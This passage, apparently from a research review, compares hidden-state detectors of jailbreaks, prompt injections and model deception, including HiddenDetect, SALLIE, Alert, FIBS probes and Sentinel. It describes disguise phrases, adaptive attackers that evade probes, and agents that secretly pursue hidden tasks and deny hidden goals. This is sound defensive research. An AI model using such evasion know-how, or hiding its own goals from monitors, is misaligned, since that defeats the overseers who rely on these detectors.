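The figures are AUROCs. Using fewer layers worked better on all three sets, and much better on FigImg, where the layers outside the range did no better than guessing and so mostly added noise. The chosen layers may have suited FigImg particularly well, because one of the unsafe prompts used to choose them asks the model to fill in an empty numbered list shown in an image, the same format as the FigImg attacks.

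The experiment shows that selecting layers matters, but it did not test a single-layer detector, so it does not show that combining several selected layers works better than using the best one alone. A plot of the hidden states showed the clearest separation between harmful and harmless prompts at layers 22 to 24, so a detector using only layer 23 would have been an obvious comparison.

The refusal signal was weaker and peaked in a later layer for jailbreaks than for direct harmful requests, and later still for some jailbreaks with images. A single layer chosen for direct requests could miss this later peak, which is another possible reason to use a range of layers. But a sum over a fixed range also falls when the whole signal is weaker, so a detector could still miss a jailbreak even if the range covers the peak.

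Jiang and colleagues also checked whether the selected layers affect refusals. They multiplied the weights of layers 16 to 29 by 1.2 and gave the model harmless prompts that contained alarming words. Refusals rose from 33 to 49. Scaling only layers 16 to 22 produced 39 refusals, and scaling only layers 23 to 29 produced 44. This suggests that layers across the range contribute to refusal, though it doesn't show that a detector needs all of them.

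In *SALLIE*, Azov, Rivlin and Shtar (2026) later reported much weaker results for HiddenDetect. They ran the public code with a LLaVA model and set a strict threshold on validation data. The detector missed all 200 image jailbreaks, which came from the same collection as FigImg. It also missed 70% of the text prompt injections, but only 17% of the text jailbreaks. A poorly placed threshold could have caused these misses without affecting AUROC. The injections may also be hard to detect because many injected instructions are harmless in themselves and give the model no reason to refuse. Azov and colleagues were comparing HiddenDetect with their own detector, so an independent replication would be useful.

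### Amplifying the signal within one layer

Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Alert*, tried to detect jailbreaks without training on any. Their classifiers learned only from harmless prompts and plain harmful requests, and were then tested on harmful requests inside jailbreak templates. The method has a layer step, a module step and a token step. The layer step compares all the layers, but the finished detector uses only the fourth layer.

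For the layer step, they estimated how far apart the hidden states of harmless, harmful and jailbreak prompts were at each layer of Llama 3. They used the symmetric Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 for two identical distributions and grows as they become more different. The divergence was largest at the third and fourth layers.

Lin and colleagues write that HiddenDetect also identified lower layers as important. However, Jiang and colleagues selected layers 16 to 29 for LLaVA and report that the difference between unsafe and safe prompts grew towards the middle of the network. The two methods measure different things, since a distance between groups of hidden states can reflect any difference between the prompts, including vocabulary and format.

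The module step replaces the hidden state with two vectors from inside the layer's feed-forward part. In many recent models, this part multiplies two vectors entry by entry before a final transformation:

product = context × gate, where context = C x and gate = act(G x)

Here x is the input to the feed-forward part, C and G are matrices of learned weights, and act is a simple nonlinear function. Multiplication can hide a useful difference. For example, if a context entry is 1 for harmless prompts and 3 for harmful ones, but the matching gate entry is 0.1 for both, the products are only 0.1 and 0.3.

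To find informative entries, Lin and colleagues compared each kind of prompt with plain harmful requests:

difference = |mean for this kind − mean for harmful requests| / standard deviation for harmful requests

An entry is good for a detector trained without jailbreaks if its difference is large for harmless prompts and small for jailbreaks. The context and gate vectors contained many such entries, with differences above 1 for harmless prompts and below 1 for jailbreaks. In the hidden states, both differences were below 1.

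They also checked whether the same entries were informative in the context and gate vectors. The top 20% of entries in each vector would have 20% of all entries in common if the two sets matched perfectly, and about 4% if they were unrelated. The actual overlap was close to the unrelated case at every cut-off they tried. This supports their explanation that the gate often reduces the informative part of the context vector.

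In the token step, the detector computes a weighted average over the prompt's tokens. It gives less weight to tokens whose vectors are far from the average harmless and harmful training prompts. With distances of 1 and 3 from one of these averages, two tokens would get weights of

e^(−1) / (e^(−1) + e^(−3)) ≈ 0.88 and e^(−3) / (e^(−1) + e^(−3)) ≈ 0.12

The detector calculates the weights once for each of the two averages, then takes the mean of the two sets of weights. This reduces the influence of strange tokens in a jailbreak template. It should help less against a fluent disguise, because the tokens may look normal. Finally, one classifier scores the context vector and another scores the gate vector, and the detector averages the two scores.

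To test their detector, Lin and colleagues applied three attack methods to harmful prompts from AdvBench, XSTest and StrongREJECT. They also wrote a harmless prompt with a similar structure and topic for each harmful one. The detector's average accuracy was 96% for Llama 3, 94% for Mistral and 90% for Vicuna, while the next-best methods reached 76%, 56% and 80%. Its lowest accuracy was 68%, for one attack on Vicuna with XSTest.

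For Llama 3 on XSTest, the detector's accuracy was 96.2% and its F1 was 96.4% for all three attacks. These figures fit a test of 158 prompts in which the detector flagged every jailbreak but also six of the 78 harmless prompts, a false positive rate of about 8%. The harmless prompts had no jailbreak template around them, so the detector may have reacted partly to the templates. Putting harmless requests inside the same templates would have better tested whether it detects intent.

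Lin and colleagues then added the steps one at a time on AdvBench with Llama 3. AutoDAN and Adaptive Attack search for wording that gets past a model's safety training, while CodeChameleon disguises requests as programming tasks.

| What the classifier uses | AutoDAN | Adaptive Attack | CodeChameleon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden state, layer 1 | 48.6% | 55.8% | 75.5% |
| Hidden state, layer 4 | 49.0% | 64.9% | 93.8% |
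| Context and gate vectors, layer 4 | 93.8% | 98.1% | 98.6% |
| The same, with token weights | 97.6% | 99.0% | 99.0% |

Moving from layer 1 to layer 4 helped with two attacks but did almost nothing for AutoDAN. Using different vectors from layer 4 raised accuracy on AutoDAN by nearly 45 percentage points, so at least for this attack, the choice of vector mattered more than the move to a deeper layer. The experiment didn't test the middle or last layers, or a classifier that combines layers, so it provides no direct evidence for premise 4.

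The claim that the detector works without jailbreak examples also needs qualification. Its classifiers were trained without jailbreaks, but Lin and colleagues used AutoDAN prompts to show which layers were most informative, and used jailbreaks again to compare the vectors inside a layer. AutoDAN was also one of the test attacks. The results for Adaptive Attack and CodeChameleon may therefore better indicate how well the detector handles unfamiliar attacks.

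### Nearest neighbours across a range of layers

SALLIE, the detector that Azov and colleagues built at the software company Intuit, stores the hidden states of about 65,000 labelled examples. When a new prompt arrives, the detector takes its last token's hidden state at each layer in a chosen range. It finds the k stored examples with the most similar hidden states at that layer and calculates the share that are malicious:

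p(l) = malicious examples among the k nearest / k

The prompt's score is the average of these shares over the range of layers. Suppose k is 5 and the range has three layers. If five, four and two of the nearest examples are malicious in the three layers respectively, the shares are 1, 0.8 and 0.4, and the score is 0.73. The versions tuned for each model first shorten the hidden states of text inputs with principal component analysis, to make the search faster and less noisy. They use the hidden states of images at full length.

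The stored examples include jailbreaks and prompt injections, in text and images, along with about 45,000 harmless inputs. Azov and colleagues tested three small open-weight models on about 1,550 malicious and 1,050 harmless inputs, mostly from other collections. For each model, they chose the k, layers and threshold that missed the fewest attacks on validation data while flagging at most 0.1% of harmless inputs.

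The best result was an F1 of 0.87 for Phi-3.5, from 80% recall and 96% precision. Gemma 3 reached 0.84 and SmolVLM2 0.52. GPT-4.1 Mini, a commercial model asked to classify the same inputs, scored 0.93.

For Phi-3.5, the detector had opposite problems with text and images, which the overall figure does not show. It flagged only 0.5% of harmless text inputs but missed 34% of text attacks, while it caught every image attack but flagged 11% of harmless images. Combining many layers did not make the threshold stable. For Gemma 3, the false positive rate on text was 6%, or 60 times the limit set on the validation data.

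The chosen layers differed widely between models. For text, they spanned the first half of the network in Gemma 3 and Phi-3.5, but the second half in SmolVLM2. For images, they spanned the second half in Gemma 3, the second quarter in Phi-3.5 and the last quarter in SmolVLM2. These results add to the disagreement over which layers are best, and the text ranges for Gemma 3 and Phi-3.5 give little reason to favour deep layers.

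Azov and colleagues also measured how much the detector depends on tuning for each model. They first used the same settings across models, with one set for text and another for images. They then chose a new threshold for each model, and finally re-tuned all the settings, including the layers. The table shows the F1 scores.

| Model and input | Common settings | New threshold | All settings new |
|---|---|---|---|
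| Gemma 3, text | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Gemma 3, images | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| Phi-3.5, text | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| Phi-3.5, images | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| SmolVLM2, text | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.57 |
| SmolVLM2, images | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.44 |

Choosing all the settings anew helped in four cases and slightly hurt in two, compared with changing only the threshold. For SmolVLM2 on text, even the common settings did better than those chosen for that model. The layers that work best on validation data may not be the best for new attacks. The same problem is the main risk of learning layer weights, which Azov and colleagues suggest as future work.

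A detector can also do well on average but miss every attack of one kind. The researchers turned 140 injections from a collection called Astra into images of text. The detector missed all of them with Gemma 3 and caught all of them with Phi-3.5. The two versions used different models as well as different layers, so the layers alone may not explain the difference.

The test doesn't show whether averaging several layers works better than using the best single one, because the seven ranges that Azov and colleagues tried each covered at least a quarter of the network. They did compare SALLIE with RCS-KCD, another nearest-neighbour method, which uses one layer chosen on the same validation data. RCS-KCD trains a small network to transform the hidden states, then subtracts the distance to the 40th-nearest malicious example from the distance to the 40th-nearest harmless one.

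On Phi-3.5, RCS-KCD had an F1 of 0.91, compared with 0.87 for SALLIE. However, RCS-KCD flagged 32% of harmless text inputs, while SALLIE flagged 0.5%. The test set contained more attacks than harmless inputs, so false alarms had little effect on F1. Balanced accuracy, the average of recall and the share of harmless inputs passed, was about 0.87 for both.

RCS-KCD's results also depended on the random starting point of its training. On text with Gemma 3, F1 was 0.94 and 0.95 in two runs but 0.32 in a third. Across text and images, the two good runs beat SALLIE and the third did much worse than it. SALLIE has no random training step, so it gives the same result each time. Its stability on this measure may therefore come from its simpler method, and the comparison can't separate the effect of that method from the effect of using several layers.

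### Deception by the model itself

A model can also act against its user without a jailbreak or prompt injection. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect when a model makes a statement that it has reason to know is false. Their dataset contains 163,016 conversations, half of which include such a falsehood. In many of the conversations, the assistant answers honestly or dishonestly and then says whether it answered truthfully.

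All the probe-based detectors use six layers, at 30%, 42%, 55%, 67%, 80% and 90% of the model's depth. Spacing the layers out should make the probes' errors less correlated than they would be with six neighbouring layers. The two simpler detectors train a separate probe on each layer. One uses linear probes and the other uses small neural networks.

To monitor an agent, a model that carries out tasks with tools, the researchers add a question after each action, such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" They fill in the answer "No" in one copy of the conversation and "Yes" in another, and compare the probes' scores. With p(l) as the probability of a falsehood at layer l, the detector calculates

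s = average over layers of [p(l) after "No" − p(l) after "Yes"]

If an agent has secretly done something else, "No" is the false answer. Each layer contributes its probe's score after "No" minus its score after "Yes", so a layer with scores of 0.8 and 0.3 contributes 0.5. The subtraction removes the effect of anything in the conversation that raises both scores equally.

The detector leaves out a layer if its probe's average training loss is 0.6 or more. Guessing gives a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69, so this excludes only probes that have learned very little. In the final detectors, all six layers passed.

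The other two detectors combine the layers before scoring. EFC rescales each token's six hidden states, joins them end to end and reduces the result to 64 numbers. It then uses each number's average across tokens and how the numbers vary together. The axial probe is a small transformer that applies attention across tokens and then across layers.

The researchers tested the detectors on SHADE-Arena, where an agent is given an ordinary task and, in half the runs, a hidden one as well. The detectors had to flag the agent's actions from the start of the hidden task onward. The table gives the results for Kimi K3, one of the three largest models in the study.

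| Detector | How it combines layers | Tokens used | Adjustable numbers | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probes | average of six scores | one | 43,014 | 0.89 |
| Small neural networks | average of six scores | one | 11.0 million | 0.94 |
| EFC | joined hidden states | last user and assistant turns | 5.5 million | 0.98 |
| Axial probe | attention across layers | last user and assistant turns | 8.1 million | 0.98 |

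EFC and the axial probe use more tokens than the other two, so their better results may not come from how they combine layers. They are also far more complex than linear probes, but the detector made of small neural networks has more parameters than either and did worse. On the other larger models, the AUROCs of all four detectors were within 0.05 of one another. At a 1% false positive rate, the averaged linear probes caught more hidden-task actions on the largest Nemotron model than the other three detectors did.

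The comparison doesn't show whether six layers work better than the best single layer, because all four detectors use all six. The researchers report the single-layer probes' results on validation data from the largest Qwen model, but only as an average over the layers. Linear probes had a mean AUROC of 0.925, compared with 0.997 for EFC. The best single layer must have done at least as well as that mean and could have done much better.

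The best probes slightly outperformed language models that monitored only the text of the agent's actions, with an AUROC of 0.987 compared with 0.977 on SHADE-Arena, and 0.980 compared with 0.976 on BashArena, a similar test. On the largest Qwen model, at a 1% false positive rate, EFC caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the hidden-task actions than a Kimi K3 monitor did. However, the researchers set each threshold using the same harmless actions on which they measured false alarms. The false positive rate can rise on new data, as it did from 0.1% to 6% in SALLIE's test with Gemma 3.

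Hidden states can help detect a model's deception when the text alone can't, a reason for using them that doesn't apply equally to user prompts. Two models can give the same denial when asked about a hidden goal, although only one has that goal, and another model that sees only the text can't tell which denial is false. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested eight versions of a Qwen model that have hidden goals and deny them. They trained one themselves and took seven from earlier research. The axial probe separated false denials from true ones with an AUROC between 0.90 and 0.997 for five of the eight.

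A much simpler method did about as well. It compared the model's probabilities of answering "Yes" and "No" when asked whether it had told the truth, so it needed no probe on any intermediate layer. Its median AUROC over the eight versions was 0.913, compared with 0.908 for the axial probe.

The evidence of a jailbreak is usually in the prompt, which a separate guard model can also process. These probes' success at detecting deception is therefore only indirect evidence for multi-layer jailbreak detectors.

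### Probes in use and their running costs

Kramár and colleagues use a middle layer of Gemini. According to Hollinsworth and colleagues, Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a defence against jailbreaks, combines several layers with a linear classifier and scores text as it arrives. The two systems protect different models and detect different things, so their use doesn't show which design is better.

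Adding layers to a linear probe takes very little extra computation. For the largest Qwen model tested by Hollinsworth and colleagues, six linear probes have 24,582 parameters in total, while the model uses about 17 billion for each token. EFC has 3.2 million, less than 0.02% of the model's figure. The added question takes more computation because the model has to process it with both answers after every action. Even so, the researchers estimate that monitoring with another large language model takes orders of magnitude more.

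Nearest-neighbour detectors need more storage and time because they keep their training examples. SALLIE's files take up 10.7 gigabytes for Gemma 3, 7.0 for Phi-3.5 and 3.3 for SmolVLM2. For a text of 1,000 tokens, running the model and scoring its hidden states took 217 milliseconds with Gemma 3, 712 with Phi-3.5 (including 420 for the nearest-neighbour search) and 260 with SmolVLM2. JailGuard, which has a model answer eight altered versions of each input and compares the replies, took about 12.9 seconds in the same study, though on different hardware.

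The search can run on all the layers at once, so searching more layers increases storage more than search time. Shortening the hidden states reduces both. For images with Gemma 3, an alternative version that kept 64 components cut the search from about one second to less than 50 milliseconds and the image files from 10.4 gigabytes to about 0.3. Its results on validation data were almost the same.

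The deepest layer a detector uses also determines how soon it can stop an attack. Alert has its result after four of Llama 3's 32 layers, so the system could reject a prompt without running the other 28. A detector that uses a layer at 90% depth has to wait until nearly the whole network has processed the prompt, but it can still block the request before the model writes its first word.

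## Sentinel, a multi-layer detector examined closely

Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Large Language Model Attacks Through the Lens of Model Cognition*, make the fullest case for combining layers. Their detector, Sentinel, looks for layers that miss different kinds of disguise and trains one classifier on all of them. (This is not the group behind TrajGuard.)

Sentinel is based on a proposed "recognition–enforcement gap". In this account, a successful jailbreak leaves signs of harm in the hidden states of the middle layers, but the later layers don't turn those signs into a refusal.

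### How Sentinel chooses its layers

The researchers train a separate probe on the last token's hidden state at every layer. Each probe is a small neural network with 100 intermediate values:

p(l) = sigmoid(w · ReLU(W h(l) + b) + c)

W is a weight matrix with 100 rows, ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and w gives each of the 100 results a weight. The researchers drop every layer whose probe has an AUROC below a chosen cut-off on held-out prompts and rank the rest by AUROC.

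They then record how each probe responds to disguised harmful prompts. Their 16 disguises are short stock phrases. Eight describe the content as fictional, artistic, virtual or non-malicious, before or after the text. The others include a role for the model to play, a change of subject and an unrelated remark about flowers. A layer's results for all the disguises form its profile.

The selection starts with the top-ranked layer and works down the list. It adds a layer only if the layer's profile differs enough from the profiles of all the layers already chosen, and it never revisits a choice, which makes it a "greedy" procedure. Suppose three layers have these invented profiles, where each figure is the probe's average score for harmful prompts in that disguise:

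| Layer | AUROC, plain prompts | Notice before the text | Notice after the text | Role-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.99 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 21 | 0.98 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 0.97 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

Layer 20 comes first. The cosine similarity between its profile and that of layer 21 is

(0.3 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.9) / (1.12 × 1.15) ≈ 0.997

With a similarity limit of 0.9, the procedure skips layer 21 as redundant. Layer 5 has a similarity of only 0.71 to layer 20, so the procedure selects it, even though its AUROC is the lowest of the three. The two selected layers compensate for each other's weaknesses, since layer 5 responds strongly to prompts that begin with a notice and layer 20 to role-play.

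The paper says it uses cosine similarity to compare layers, but its plots include negative values, which cosine similarity can't produce when all the scores are positive. The plots probably show correlation, which compares how two profiles rise and fall around their own averages. In the example, layers 20 and 5 have a correlation of −1. Different layers could pass the same limit depending on which measure the code uses.

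Either measure favors a layer that is different, even if it is useless. Suppose layer 2 has an AUROC of 0.96 and a profile of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.1. Its cosine similarity to both chosen layers is 0.81, so it would be selected too, despite giving low scores to every disguise. The AUROC cut-off doesn't prevent this, because it applies to undisguised prompts. A profile also averages over prompts, so it can't show whether two layers miss the same prompts within a disguise.

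Finally, the researchers join the hidden states of the chosen layers end to end and train one classifier on the result. For this step, they list only the undisguised training set used for the probes. The disguises therefore influence which layers the classifier uses, but not how it weights them. If every chosen layer separates the training prompts almost perfectly, the classifier can't learn from those prompts to rely on layer 5 when a notice in front of the text makes layer 20 misleading.

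Liu and colleagues call the classifier a logistic regression when describing the method, but a neural network with 100 intermediate values, like the probes, when describing the implementation. For Llama 3.1 8B, where they use five layers of 4,096 entries each, the logistic regression would have 20,481 adjustable numbers and the network about two million. They give the size as under five million, which fits the network better. The difference matters because a logistic regression can only add up the evidence from each layer, whereas a network could learn to flag a prompt when any one layer gives a strong signal.

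The procedure selected these layers:

| Model | Layers in the model | Layers selected |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 28 | 1, 3, 6, 10, 12, 19, 21 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 28 | 1, 3, 6, 8, 14, 20 |
| Qwen3 4B | 36 | 3, 4, 9, 12, 19, 24, 31 |
| Qwen3 8B | 36 | 1, 4, 7, 12, 16, 21, 28, 32 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 28 | 1, 2, 3, 6, 20 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 1, 6, 9, 11, 20 |

Most of the selected layers lie in the first half of the network, and five of the six selections include layer 1. For Llama 3.2 3B, the procedure chose the first three layers although it is meant to avoid near-duplicates, so profiles apparently change quickly near that model's input.

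For a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters, extracting the hidden states took about eight minutes and training the detector took about eleven, on one graphics processor. Liu and colleagues estimate that Sentinel then adds around 50 milliseconds per prompt.

### Which disguises each depth misses

The best evidence for combining layers comes from the profiles. Detection rates for undisguised harmful prompts were high at most layers. For disguised prompts, the rates depended on both the layer and the position of the added phrase.

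In Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, probes on early layers caught most prompts that began with a notice, but probes on deeper layers caught far fewer. In Qwen3 4B, a notice that the content was fictional barely affected the early layers, but probes on the final layers missed most of these prompts. Notices placed after the text mainly disrupted the middle layers. Role-play had the opposite effect from opening notices in at least Qwen3 8B, where later layers responded to it more strongly. Early layers in that model did better on prompts recast as questions.

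The profiles show that different layers fail on different kinds of attack, and that the final layers miss some prompts an early layer catches. This is evidence against the simple version of premise 2, that deeper layers are always better, and for premise 4.

The early layers' success is easy to explain, though. A notice placed before the harmful text leaves its wording unchanged, so a probe that relies on wording should still catch it. The notice changes what the whole prompt appears to mean, which may be why it affects deeper layers more. If so, premise 2 is right that early layers encode wording and deep layers encode meaning, but a false statement about the text can mislead a detector that relies on meaning.

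The profiles include only harmful prompts. A probe that flagged anything with an unusual opening would also have a high detection rate on prompts with a notice in front. To rule this out, the researchers would have to put the same notices on harmless texts and count the false alarms at each layer.

### How far a disguise moves the hidden states

Liu and colleagues also measured how much each disguise changes the hidden states. At every layer they calculated the cosine similarity C(l) between the original harmful prompt and its disguised version, then averaged the differences from 1 over all L layers:

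index = [(1 − C(1)) + … + (1 − C(L))] / L

For three layers with similarities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, the index would be (0.1 + 0.2 + 0.6) / 3 = 0.3. They call this the Attack Consistency Index, although a higher value means less consistency. They calculated it relative to the original harmful prompt and again relative to a harmless prompt of similar content.

| Model, and what the disguised prompt is compared with | Notice before | Notice after | Change of meaning, such as role-play | Small inserted phrase |
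|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, harmful original | 0.09 | 0.47 | 0.26 | 0.09 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, harmless counterpart | 0.22 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.23 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, harmful original | 0.09 | 0.47 | 0.26 | 0.08 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, harmless counterpart | 0.28 | 0.67 | 0.38 | 0.26 |

Liu and colleagues distinguish stealthy disguises from disruptive ones. In their interpretation, a notice at the start or a small inserted phrase preserves the harmful content but moves the hidden states towards those of harmless text, while a notice at the end moves them away from those of both harmful and harmless text.

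The figures don't establish that the stealthy disguises move prompts towards harmless text, because the table doesn't give the distance between the undisguised prompt and its harmless counterpart. All the disguised prompts remained closer to the harmful original than to the harmless text. A few added words would probably leave the vector near where it started, whether or not they made the attack more effective, and the paper doesn't give a success rate for each type of disguise.

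The large difference between notices before and after the text may arise partly because all these measurements use the last token. A prompt with a notice in front still ends in the same words as the original. With a notice at the end, the two vectors being compared follow different words, so a lower similarity is unsurprising.

The researchers plotted the similarity by layer for Qwen2.5 7B. For disguises that change the meaning, it was about 0.7 to 0.8 from the earliest layers, stayed level through the middle layers and fell below 0.6 after layer 25 of 28. They interpret the late fall as the point where the model abandons its refusal. But Skean and colleagues suggest that the last layers also specialise in predicting the next word, and a disguised prompt can lead to a different next word even if the model was never going to refuse.

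A more direct result is that disguises that change the meaning reduced the models' refusals by 41%, while the performance of probes on middle layers fell by only 6%. This fits the finding by Zhao and colleagues that harmfulness and refusal are separate signals, and is good evidence that a probe can keep working when refusal fails. However, the paper gives these figures in its discussion without the underlying results, and doesn't say which models they cover or which measure of probe performance they use. Stock phrases also leave the original wording in place, so the small fall doesn't show that the probes had detected intent.

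### Captions and home scenes

What the probes learned depends on their training data. The 1,000 harmful examples were software-generated captions of sexually explicit images from the web. The 1,000 harmless examples were sentences about life at home, written by a language model.

Liu and colleagues say they matched the harmless sentences to the harmful ones in structure, to stop the probes from relying on superficial vocabulary. The two sentences in their illustration match closely. Both describe red-haired people enjoying themselves in a living room, and only one is sexualised. But they gave the language model no caption to match, and asked it only for sentences of up to 20 words showing the beauty of home life, with "warmth, comfort, or happiness". Sentences produced this way would differ from web captions in tone and style as well as in sexual content.

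Neither class contains requests. The harmful captions only describe pictures, so the probes had no examples of harmful intent in the sense used here. The probes could instead learn to recognise sexual vocabulary, the style of automatic captions, or the absence of a warm, homely tone.

The results by layer are consistent with this. In Qwen3 4B, probes could hardly separate the two classes at the embedding stage, before the first layer, but separated them well at layer 1. The first layer can reveal which words a text contains but little about how they combine, so this sharp improvement would be expected if wording were sufficient. Recall at low false positive rates was steadier in deeper layers, but the task never required more than vocabulary and style.

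*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) describes an early-layer probe that largely detected topic instead of harm. The probe separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.643, but separated two collections of harmless text with an AUROC of 0.866. A middle-layer probe was much better at separating harmful from harmless prompts, with an AUROC of 0.933. Sentinel relies heavily on early layers, and its researchers don't report a similar check on harmless text.

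### The benchmark results

Liu and colleagues tested Sentinel on four datasets. SneakyPrompt, I2P and MMA contain prompts for image generators, many of them written to get past filters for sexual content. The fourth, Labelled, mixes tweets, descriptions of harmful behaviour and synthetic text. Across six models, Sentinel's average accuracy on the four datasets ranged from 0.905 to 0.937, compared with 0.583 for Llama Guard 3 and 0.824 for a classifier for sexual text. Liu and colleagues say they cover seven models, but their tables report only resource use for the seventh, which has 72 billion parameters.

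On the three image-prompt collections, Sentinel caught between 76% and 99% of the harmful prompts and raised no false alarms. This shows some ability to generalise, because filters had missed many of these prompts in their original form. But the prompts are close in subject to the training captions, and the paper doesn't say where the harmless test examples came from. If they were more home scenes, the absence of false alarms would be little evidence that Sentinel generalises.

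Labelled is the best test of the four because its texts resemble neither training class. The table gives the results, including the share of harmless texts flagged, which is calculated from the published accuracy, precision and recall.

| Model | Accuracy | AUROC | Harmless texts flagged | Recall at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.839 | 0.72 | 96% | 14% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.837 | 0.75 | 97% | 26% |
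| Qwen3 4B | 0.844 | 0.60 | 100% | 21% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.845 | 0.71 | 98% | 5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.844 | 0.76 | 91% | 18% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.843 | 0.78 | 96% | 25% |

About 84% of the texts in this collection are harmful, so a detector that flagged all of them would have an accuracy of about 0.84. Sentinel flagged nearly all of them. A probe trained to separate sexual captions from cosy sentences may treat almost any other text as harmful.

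The AUROC shows that the scores still contained some useful information. A higher threshold would therefore have helped, but not enough for practical use. With false alarms limited to 1% of harmless texts, Sentinel would have caught between 5% and 26% of the harmful ones. (For Llama 3.1 8B, an appendix gives an AUROC of 0.88 instead of 0.78, but only the lower figure fits the published average.)

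#### Asking the model instead

The researchers also compared Sentinel with the models' own safety ratings. They asked each model to rate prompts from 0 (harmful) to 100 (safe) and counted anything below 50 as harmful. The models' average accuracy was between 0.647 and 0.815, well below Sentinel's.

For the two Qwen3 models, however, the AUROCs of these ratings appear to be inverted. On the image-prompt collections they were between 0.005 and 0.19, far worse than guessing. But according to the same appendix, the ratings would catch 61% to 98% of the harmful prompts at a false positive rate of 0.1%, which is impossible with such low AUROCs. Both sets of figures make sense if the AUROC calculation treated high safety ratings as signs of harm.

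With those values reversed, the ratings' AUROC across all four collections averages about 0.90 for Qwen3 4B and 0.94 for Qwen3 8B, compared with 0.90 and 0.93 for Sentinel. For these models, asking a question seems to have ranked prompts about as well as probing seven or eight layers. The ratings' lower accuracy came largely from the fixed threshold of 50.

Accuracy can also mislead because the test sets sometimes differed. On I2P with Qwen2.5 1.5B, Sentinel had an accuracy of 0.970, and the model's own ratings had 0.396. The published recall figures imply that half of the prompts in Sentinel's test were harmful, compared with 82% in the test of the ratings. The ratings caught 27% of the harmful prompts with no false alarms, so their accuracy on an evenly divided set would have been 0.63. Sentinel still did much better, catching 94% of the harmful prompts in its test.

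#### Other internal detectors

Sentinel's largest lead over other detectors that use a model's internals came on a collection of prompt injections and jailbreaks from the company Qualifire. Its accuracy was 0.91, compared with 0.72 for JBShield, which looks for harmful and jailbreak-related concepts in individual layers, and 0.67 for both GradSafe, which analyses the model's gradients, and HiddenDetect.

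Liu and colleagues describe this collection as 5,000 jailbreak prompts. HiddenLayer, a company that develops its own detector, says in its guide *Evaluating Prompt Injection Datasets* (2025) that 60% of them are harmless. Liu and colleagues also report that the probes for Llama 3.1 8B flagged 91.1% of the prompts as unsafe, which is almost the same as the accuracy. The two figures would be equal if every prompt in the test counted as an attack.

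If the researchers used only the 2,000 real attacks, 0.91 is a good recall, but the comparison has no false positive rate. If they used all 5,000 prompts and counted them all as attacks, Sentinel must have flagged at least 85% of the harmless ones. Either way, the comparison favours whichever detector flags the most prompts, and Sentinel flagged nearly everything in Labelled. The other detectors may have scored lower partly because they flag prompts less readily.

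The paper repeats the comparison on Labelled, where Sentinel's accuracy was 0.84 and JBShield's was 0.82. Flagging every text would also score 0.84, so Sentinel's lead means little.

In a test on conversations with several turns, Sentinel was 97% accurate without further training. The harmless conversations came from one collection and the attacks from another, so differences in style may have helped Sentinel tell them apart.

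### Several layers against the best one

The most important claim for premise 4 is that Sentinel outperforms single-layer detectors. Liu and colleagues list it among their main claims in the guide to their published code and refer to the table of benchmark results. But neither that table nor the fuller results in the appendices include single layers. Comparisons with JBShield and HiddenDetect can't replace a single-layer test, because those detectors differ from Sentinel in method and training as well as in how they use layers.

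The paper uses two plots to compare a single layer with the combined layers. In a two-dimensional map of hidden states from layer 20 of Qwen2.5 7B, safe and unsafe prompts overlap a good deal, while in a map of the combined layers they form clearer groups. The maps use t-SNE, a method designed to keep similar points together, but it can distort the distances between groups. A classifier using all the dimensions might still separate prompts that overlap on such a map, so a comparison of recall and false alarms would have been more informative.

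Two experiments in the appendices vary the design, but neither answers the question. When the researchers replaced the chosen layers with less suitable ones, accuracy fell only from 0.932 to 0.903. They take this to mean the signal is spread across the network. The small drop also suggests that choosing layers carefully adds little, and perhaps that one good layer would do nearly as well.

The other experiment averaged the hidden states of all tokens instead of using the last one, and accuracy on SneakyPrompt dropped to 0.332. The explanation in the paper is that averaging dilutes the signal. Dilution alone should bring a detector close to guessing, but 0.332 is worse than always giving the same answer, which would score at least 0.4 on a set with 40% harmful prompts, as in the Qwen3 tests. A poor threshold or a mismatch between training and test data seems more likely, especially since averaging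 over tokens worked as a baseline for Kramár and colleagues.

The *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) includes the kind of test that the Sentinel paper lacks. The SingProbe developers kept a detector's design and training the same and changed only the number of layers it used, from one to eight. The single-layer version used the last layer.

| What the detector judges | One layer | Three layers |
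|---|---|---|
| Safety of a finished reply | 0.965 | 0.968 |
| Safety of a reply as it arrives | 0.977 | 0.982 |
| False statements (hallucinations) | 0.775 | 0.796 |

When the detector judged the safety of users' prompts, its AUROC stayed between 0.956 and 0.958 however many layers it used, so combining layers made almost no difference to ordinary prompt detection. Additional layers helped more with false statements, where eight layers reached an AUROC of 0.799. Combining layers could still help against disguises that affect layers differently, since an average over a general test set might hide an improvement on a few difficult attacks.

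The missing comparison for Sentinel would be easy to make, because the published code already trains a probe for every layer of Qwen3 4B. The comparison would also need harmless examples from an unrelated source.

### Attackers who know the detector

Only one test gives a direct numerical comparison between one layer and several. It used an adaptive attacker with full access to the model, the detector and its threshold. The attacker evaded a single-layer version of Sentinel every time. With the full version, the attacker's success rate rose from 17% to at most 58%.

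Other evidence suggests that a single layer gives little protection in this situation. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, a probe on a middle layer blocked 89 of 100 plain harmful prompts but none of 300 prepared by an adaptive attacker. The attack lowered all 300 scores below the threshold.

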